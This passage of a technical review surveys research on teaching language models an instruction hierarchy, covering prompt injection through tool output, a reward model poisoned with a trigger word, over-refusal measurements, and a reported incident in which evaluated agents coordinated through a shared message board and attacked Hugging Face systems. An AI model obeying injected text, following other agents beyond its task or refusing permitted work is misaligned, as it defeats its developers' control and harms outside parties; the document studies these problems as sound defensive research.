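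Training on conflicting instructions might teach a model a habit that hurts it on ordinary prompts. Chen and colleagues describe what the models learn as treating the high-priority instruction as a function and the lower-priority message as its data. This would help a model resist commands hidden in a document, but it would be a mistake on an ordinary prompt, where the model should carry out the user's request. Average scores on eight benchmarks without conflicting instructions rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma, which suggests that the models mostly avoided this mistake.

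Some conflict resistance rates exceeded 100%, meaning the model scored higher with a conflict than without one. For example, scores of 72% with the conflict and 60% without it give a rate of 120%. Chen and colleagues call this over-defence and count it as a fault. They saw it in a small fraction of cases. They suggest adding conflict-free examples to the training data, but have not tested this.

Chen and colleagues also added the new pairs to 6,306 pairs from HieraSuite. Training on the combined data raised the average rate by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma compared with training on the HieraSuite pairs alone, while average conflict-free scores fell by 0.2 and 0.9. They conclude that models learn something from conflicts between goals that they don't learn from the other types. However, the combined set was two and a half times as large and gave the model 248 updates instead of 99.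 Adding the same number of HieraSuite pairs instead would have shown how much of the gain came from more training.

None of the tests used attacks designed against the trained models. The results therefore show that the models handle conflicts better on fixed test sets, but not how they would perform against an attacker who could adapt.

### Offsets that depend on the levels in conflict

Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that some violations are worse than others. A web page that overrides a platform's safety rules does more damage than one that overrides a user's request. They use a hierarchy with five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. Their loss adds an offset δ that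 depends on which two levels conflict:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})-\delta\big)$$

The offset is equivalent to raising the reference margin by δ/β, so the policy's margin has to be that much larger before the pair's weight falls to one half. In the linear version, δ is 0.3 times the number of steps between the two levels. The bilateral version multiplies this by the number of levels below the higher-priority one, so violations of the platform's rules count most. With β = 0.1, the offsets are as follows.

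| Conflict | Extra margin, linear | Extra margin, bilateral | Starting weight, bilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform against developer | 3 | 12 | 0.77 |
| Platform against tool output | 12 | 48 | 0.99 |
| Developer against user | 6 | 18 | 0.86 |
| User against tool output | 3 | 3 | 0.57 |

An offset also preserves more of the training signal on pessimistic pairs. If the reference margin is −30, the pair's weight under plain DPO is 0.05 when the policy margin reaches zero. With the bilateral offset, the weight is 0.86 if tool output conflicts with the platform's rules, but only 0.06 if it conflicts with the user's message. Unlike the correction in Hybrid-DPO, the offset depends only on the levels, not on whether the reference ranks the pair differently from the label.

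Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,700 preference pairs. About 2,000 of these were calibration pairs, in which a lower-level instruction was harmless and the preferred response followed it. These pairs had no offset and were meant to prevent needless refusals. Special markers showed the model where each level began and ended, and a segment embedding, a learned vector added to every token, identified the token's level.

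The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-level instruction and not the lower-level one, averaged over the ten pairs of levels. The third column is for the same kind of conflicts written as plain text without markers, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Conflicts, with markers | Conflicts, plain text | Harmless prompts refused |
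|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 66.0 | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 49.3 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 81.4 | 79.0 | 12.0 |
| Linear offset | 71.9 | 84.3 | 2.4 |
| Bilateral offset | 83.8 | 79.3 | 5.7 |
| Linear offset, no segment embeddings | 67.7 | 81.0 | 57.6 |

The first row makes the benefit of training look larger than it is, because the untrained model had never seen the markers and gave an empty answer to about half of the marked prompts. On plain text it already followed the higher-level instruction 66% of the time, and DPO raised this by 13 points.

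The comparison between the two offsets is harder to interpret. The bilateral version beat plain DPO by 2.4 points on marked conflicts, which is about one standard error for a test of 458 prompts. Its lower refusal rate is clearer, at about five standard errors. But the linear offset, which is smaller than the bilateral one, did almost ten points worse than plain DPO. If bigger offsets simply improved compliance, it should have scored between the other two. Bolliger and Jäger describe the linear offset as a regulariser that trades some compliance for fewer refusals. They trained each version only once, so chance in training could also explain some of the difference.

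Removing the segment embeddings left compliance mostly intact, but the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that it could detect the marker around a passage but could not connect it to a level, so it refused by default. Refusing may be the easiest compromise for a network that cannot distinguish message sources.

Training in these runs had three stages, and the reference changed between them. The first stage covered conflicts between distant levels, and the last added conflicts between neighbouring levels. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in each stage became both the reference and the starting point for the next. In preliminary runs, Bolliger and Jäger had instead used the model from the end of each stage as the next reference, but by then it had overfitted, and the drift grew from stage to stage. They do not give figures for this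 and did not compare the moving reference with a fixed one.

This schedule probably weakened the reference's pull more for some conflicts than for others. Pairs between distant levels appeared in all three stages, each time with a newer reference, while pairs between neighbouring levels appeared only in the last. Three rounds at β = 0.1 correspond to one round at about 0.033 by the calculation for repeated rounds, but this is only approximate because each stage was stopped early. The model with the bilateral offset resolved 97.5% of conflicts between the platform and tool output correctly, compared with 71.9% of those between neighbouring levels. The more distant conflicts also had larger offsets and more training, and the untrained model already handled them better, so this difference is weak evidence of the reference's own effect.

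Bolliger and Jäger varied β before the main experiment. With the linear offset and a fixed reference, they tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found accuracies of 98.6%, 99.2% and 99.3% on held-out pairs. Accuracy varied little with β, but a pair counted as correct whenever the policy margin exceeded the reference margin, even if the policy still favoured the wrong response. The test therefore could not detect the main harm that a strong pull toward the reference might do. They also did not compare how the three models answered prompts.

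### Conflicts written by an attacker during training

A model can learn to handle a fixed set of conflicts and still fail on new ones. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI therefore have a second model write new conflicts during training. Their dataset, IH-Challenge, supplies the high-priority instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it. The second model, acting as an attacker, writes the lower-priority message.

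The attacker is a language model without safety training. It proposes a message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it within a limited number of attempts. That model then answers the final prompt several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass the check more likely. The attacker never changes, but the conflicts get harder because the model it attacks keeps improving.

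The underlying tasks are easy so that a failure reflects the model prioritizing the wrong instruction rather than lacking ability. Checking responses with a program also avoids the errors of a learned reward model, which were one of the original reasons for using a KL penalty.

Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5-Mini. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. On OpenAI's internal test of multi-turn conversations, the score for conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95, but the score for conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86.

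The trained model also held up better against human attackers who could adapt their attempts. Guo and colleagues paid 127 workers to break the models and offered bounties for success. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. When the trained model also checked its own answers for violations, they succeeded on 7.1%. But when Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

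To discourage needless refusals, one group of training tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden. For instance, the system message contains a password labelled as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it. Training without this group raised robustness slightly, to 95.7%, but lowered the score on harmless requests that look forbidden from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. These drops are direct evidence that training on conflicts alone can make a model refuse too much, which calibration pairs are meant to prevent.

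The main text of Guo and colleagues' paper does not say which reference policy or value of β the reinforcement learning used, and it does not compare settings of either. The researchers limit unwanted drift by mixing ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, into the training. This preserved scores on science and mathematics, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model might have prevented some of that loss, though it might also have reduced robustness.

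### Training models to reason about priority

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to work out which instruction has priority before they answer. They took 7,192 prompts whose system message sets a constraint that a program can check, such as answering only yes, no or maybe. For half of them, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's message so that it conflicted with the constraint, for instance by asking for a detailed review. The correct response still had to satisfy the system message, so the original checking program could be used unchanged.

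The model writes out its reasoning and then its answer, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass the check. A hint in the system message tells the model to think about how the two messages relate and to prioritize the system message. The table shows scores on the conflicting prompts in IHEval, a public test of the instruction hierarchy.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and hint | After training |
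|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |

Training raised the scores of the three smaller Qwen models by about 17 to 23 points compared with the same models given the hint. For the newest and largest model, the hint alone raised the score by 20 points and training added only 1.5. That model could apparently already apply the hierarchy once given the hint.

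The gain for Qwen3-8B came partly from general practice at following constraints. When Zheng and colleagues trained it on the same number of prompts without conflicts, it scored 54.0, compared with 63.5 when conflicts were included. They had Claude check 500 of the rewritten prompts, and about 12% contained no real conflict, so cleaner data might have helped more.

Reasoning during training seems to protect against needless refusals. Qwen3-14B gave acceptable responses to 12.8% of the harmless requests in a safety test when trained without reasoning, compared with 96.4% when trained with it. The version trained with reasoning also complied with fewer harmful requests when the system message contained safety rules, 31.8% compared with 49.6% before training, even though the training data contained no safety examples. However, the success rate of attacks with injected instructions rose from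 39.5% to 57.9% for Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning, using LoRA adapters, raised Qwen3-8B's score on IHEval's conflicting prompts to 66.4, slightly higher than reinforcement learning did. But its score on mathematics problems fell to 85.8%, compared with 94.2% after reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues report the algorithm, batch size and number of steps for their reinforcement learning, but not a reference policy or β, so the comparison does not show whether a KL penalty helped preserve the model's performance on mathematics.

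The hint might improve a reference policy without changing its parameters. In DPO, the policy and the reference receive the same prompt. If a developer added the hint to every training prompt, the reference would probably favour the higher-priority response more often. Zheng and colleagues did not use DPO, so this remains untested.

### Why a fixed reference should matter most here

There is a good case that a fixed reference does the most harm on conflicting prompts, but this is an inference, because none of these studies varied the reference or β and then compared how the trained models behaved on conflicting and ordinary prompts.

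A rule determines the label on a conflicting prompt, so the reference policy has few wrong labels to protect against. The starting model also often handles these prompts poorly. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 78.8% on IHEval when the instructions agreed and 25.1% when they conflicted. A model that can do the task but fails when a lower-priority message interferes probably gives the rejected response the higher probability on many pairs. DPO's training signal fades too early on these "pessimistic" pairs.

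The pairs from Chen and colleagues seem to support this, since before training Qwen3.5-9B produced the exact preferred output on only 19.8% of the prompts and Gemma4-12B-it on 42.3%. But a model can miss that output without following the user. Qwen matched neither output on 7,511 prompts, so it followed the user exactly on only about 140 and the system message on roughly 1,900. In most of the 7,511 cases, it named the right task but carried it out incorrectly. Gemma complied more often, but by the same calculation it also followed the user more often, on about 23% of the prompts. Low compliance can therefore reflect difficulty carrying out the task as much as a preference for the wrong instruction.

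A reference that gives neither instruction priority might not do unusually badly on these pairs. Its margin would depend mostly on which operation it tends to make more likely. Since every pair has a counterpart with the roles swapped, the two margins would be roughly opposite, and about half of the pairs would be pessimistic. That is not far above the 45% that Yuan and colleagues measured on general instructions. Only a reference that regularly favored the user's instruction would do much worse.

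The size of the reference margin also affects how quickly the model learns. At β = 0.1, a reference that favours the wrong response by nine to one hardly slows learning, but a reference margin of −30 slows it a great deal. Margins that large are plausible for the text-processing pairs because a sentence in a simple cipher, for example, consists of many improbable tokens.

Chen and colleagues' gains show that a model can learn the hierarchy with a fixed reference at β = 0.1. They do not show how much more it would have learned if it had been held less closely to the reference, or how much its ordinary answers would then have worsened. A first step would be to calculate the two starting models' margins on the 9,544 pairs. This requires no training and would show how often, and by how much, each reference favours the wrong instruction.

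## Tests of finished models and reports from deployment

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers had trained themselves. Researchers can't control the training of finished chat models, but testing them shows how often conflicting instructions cause failures in models that people use.

### How strictness, wording and delivery change the result

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) studied which circumstances make a model abandon the higher-priority instruction. They wrote 2,323 test cases with a conflict and 365 without one. In 499 of the conflicts, a user's request goes against the system message. In the rest, the conflicting instruction is in tool output, such as an email the user asked the model to summarise. They ran every case five times on 32 model configurations, 19 closed and 13 with published weights. The configurations included versions of Claude,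 GPT, Grok, Gemma, GLM and Qwen, and some were the same model at different reasoning settings.

The tests vary three factors, and the first two mean different things for the two kinds of conflict:

- **Strictness.** A basic system message simply states the rule. A stricter one adds an order to ignore attempts to override it, and the strictest also prescribes a refusal that the model must give. In the tool tests, the system message contains no warning about tool output, a short one, or a detailed one.
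- **Wording of the request.** If the system message forbids the word "example", the user either asks the model to say it or asks what "e.g." means. In the tool tests, the user's request is harmless and either names the tool or describes the desired outcome.
- **Delivery.** The instruction in the tool output is simply added at the end, formatted to look separate from the tool's data, preceded by a summary of that data, or accompanied by a request to drop the user's task. Each version builds on the one before.

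The table gives the average percentage of conflicts in which the 32 configurations kept to the higher-priority instruction.

| Setting | System message against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, or no warning | 78.3 | 63.4 |
| Stricter rule, or short warning | 93.2 | 69.3 |
| Strictest rule, or detailed warning | 85.0 | 76.2 |
| Direct request, or tool named | 85.8 | 67.7 |
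| Indirect request, or outcome described | 83.1 | 71.6 |
| Instruction added at the end | – | 75.4 |
| Formatted to look separate | – | 69.6 |
| With a summary of the data | – | 69.6 |
| With a request to drop the task | – | 64.0 |

The strictness of the rule made the largest difference to the pass rate, and the wording of the request made the smallest. The pass rate fell from 93.2% to 85.0% at the strictest level, but models also had to give the prescribed refusal to pass at that level, so the fall does not show that they broke the rule more often.

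The averages hide large differences between models. The last two columns below show how much a detailed warning helped against instructions in tool output.

| Model | System against user | User against tool output | Tool output, no warning | Tool output, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3 | 97.2 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
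| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 | 31.0 | 88.9 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 61.4 | 83.4 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite scored about equally badly. A detailed warning nearly tripled Grok's score but barely changed Nova's. Grok could evidently recognise instructions in tool output and ignore them, but did not do so by default. Nova and Qwen may hardly distinguish such instructions from the user's. If so, training that kept them less close to the reference policy would not have helped them much.

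Models also protected some requirements much better than others. When tool output contained instructions to close other customers' support tickets, the models resisted 94.0% of the time on average, but they resisted only 45.9% of the time when the instructions were to change the language of the answer. McCauley and colleagues cannot rule out that developers had specifically trained their models against some of the tested actions. Training data that covered harmful actions but not changes of language would produce this pattern regardless of the reference policy.

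The models passed 96.6% of the system-message tests and 98.3% of the tool tests when there was no conflict, so general incompetence does not explain the low scores. When they resisted in the tool tests, they usually still did the user's task rather than refusing to do anything. In a sample of 10,000 passes from these tests, a judge model rated the task as fully completed in 79% and substantially completed in another 17%. But the conflicts come from fixed templates with a single user message, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these scores suggest.

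### Readiness to refuse and the ability to tell requests apart

A stricter system message might make a model better at recognising what it should refuse, or just readier to refuse everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. Then

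$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The first quantity, *d*′, is discriminability, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, *c*, is the response criterion, and a lower value means that the model refuses more readily.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d*′ | *c* |
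|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 50% | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Model C | 88% | 12% | 2.4 | 0 |

Models B and C both refuse 88% of harmful requests. Model B does so by refusing more requests of every kind, while model C is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would give them the same score.

Preference training could in principle cause either change. Suppose the labels correctly favour refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with a reward gap of 0.5 in each case. If β = 0.5 and the reference policy is neutral between refusing and answering, the margin identity gives model A. If the reference instead leans toward refusal by a margin of 1 on every request, it gives model B. Keeping the neutral reference and halving β gives model C. A reference that leans the same way on every request therefore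 mostly shifts the criterion, while a weaker pull toward the reference improves discriminability, provided the labels are right.

Gupta and Tanwisuth changed only the system message of finished models. They wrote 72 system messages covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with instructions for uncertain cases. They tested ten models with published weights on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests, and three frontier models on much smaller sets.

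Making the messages more explicit lowered the average criterion from 0.506 to 0.435 and then to 0.363, but barely changed average discriminability (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A model with these average values would refuse about 75% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones under the vague messages, and about 80% and 6% under the most explicit. The choice of priority had a similar effect. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing than when told to prioritize answering, while average discriminability differed by at most 0.21 between priorities.

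The choice of model affected discriminability far more than the wording of the system message did. Among the ten models that received the full set of requests, discriminability ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. The results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are too uncertain to rank these models, because each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests, and only eight of the requests common to all 13 models were harmful.

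The measurements also depend on what counts as a refusal. A response that declines the dangerous part of a request and offers a safe alternative counts as not refusing, so a model that often responds this way looks worse at telling requests apart than it is. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of 105 responses. Most disagreements were about responses that offered safe alternatives.

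Given these results, stricter rules in IH-Benchmark may also have worked by making models more cautious in general. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because models had a high pass rate on prompts with a rule but no conflict. Gupta and Tanwisuth included conflicting prompts in their study but calculated discriminability only for harmful and harmless requests, so it remains unclear whether a system message improves a model's ability to recognise a conflict.

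### Reward models that reverse a preference after rewording

Some failures may begin in the reward model, before the policy is trained. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether a reward model still ranks two responses correctly after a rewording that preserves their meaning. If the model fails this test, a developer who uses it to label preference pairs will get contradictory labels for equivalent responses.

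The tests started with pairs of responses that the reward model ranked correctly. For each response, the researchers found the five tokens the score was most sensitive to, and GPT-4o rewrote the text at those places. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the ranking flipped. The table gives the results for pairs about harmlessness from Anthropic's comparisons and for pairs of true and false answers to factual questions.

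| Reward model | Harmlessness: correct at first | Harmlessness: flipped | Factual: correct at first | Factual: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 63.6% | 27.7% |

These flip rates are higher than ordinary rewording would cause, because the procedure searched for a version that flipped the ranking. They are also percentages of only the pairs ranked correctly at first, which were a minority of the factual pairs for the first three models. On harmlessness, the models with higher initial accuracy had lower flip rates, so some of the flipped pairs were probably ones that the reward model had ranked correctly by a narrow margin or by luck.

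In a second test, adding a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one flipped between 24% and 99% of rankings. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a warning that a response may be harmful is new information that a person might reasonably take into account.

Poisoned-Reward 7B was trained on data in which 10% of the examples were deliberately corrupted. Adding a single trigger word to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct harmlessness rankings. Corrupted labels can thus teach a reward model to reverse its preferences on some prompts while it looks normal on others.

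The researchers blame what they call unstable features, which help predict labels in the training data but change a lot when the text is reworded. They found them using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. For the Llama-based Skywork model, a classifier using these features distinguished flipped harmlessness pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% when it used the raw internal activity.

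This supports the idea of distinct unstable features, but the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing style. When Claude did the rewriting instead, accuracy fell to 72.5%. Comparing rewordings that flipped the ranking with those that did not would separate the two explanations better.

The study tests two repairs, neither of which retrains the reward model. One suppresses the 200 features that rise most after rewording. The other learns a correction from all the features and adds it to the score. On reworded harmlessness pairs, suppression restored the correct ranking in 26% to 44% of cases and the learned correction in 21% to 65%. Random guessing would have restored it in half. The learned correction did better on the factual pairs, at 52% to 82%, and against the added warnings and praise, at 81% to 100%. For one model, the Qwen-based Skywork model, suppression also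 lowered accuracy on a general benchmark from 83% to about 60%, while the learned correction left it unchanged.

None of these tests trained a policy on the unstable scores, so they do not show whether the wrong labels would change a policy's behaviour or largely cancel out.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged messages through a shared tool. Under the instruction hierarchy described by Guo and colleagues, such messages are tool output and cannot authorise anything that the developer has not allowed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200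 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, which others accepted and passed on in part. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this agent. Some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Messages from other agents in effect served as permission, though the agents may not have mistaken them for authorisation. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and the assignments promised a way to pass anyway, so the agents may have followed them because they were useful. OpenAI also notes that the models were running without the system prompts and safeguards used in its products.

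### What published training recipes can explain

A failure in deployment does not show which part of training caused it. In the running example at β = 0.5, a model trained with correct labels and a reference that favours French gives the correct English post a probability of 0.23. A model trained with wrong labels and a neutral reference gives it 0.27. The two models would be hard to distinguish on a benchmark, but lowering β would raise this probability for the first and reduce it for the second.

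Distinguishing such cases requires knowing the objective, the labels and the reference, and most developers do not publish all of these. Published weights are not enough, because they contain the result of training but do not reveal what caused it. The same lack of information affects investigations of incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI notes that it had trained the internal research model during a period when agents already had an unintended message board. This timing makes a link to training plausible but does not by itself establish one.

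A few developers publish their settings, such as the Zephyr and Tulu 2 teams, which both used β = 0.1. Others report leaving out the KL penalty, including the GLM-4.5 team and the research institute Ai2 for its open Olmo models. Without the penalty, the reinforcement-learning objective contains no reference policy to update, although the model being trained still starts from an earlier model.

Even a published training recipe explains little about a model's behavior without a comparison model. GLM 5, which followed the user over tool output in 71.9% of conflicts, comes from the same developer as GLM-4.5. If GLM 5's training also omitted the penalty, as GLM-4.5's did, we couldn't tell from this score whether the omission helped or hurt, because there is no second GLM 5 trained on the same data with the penalty.
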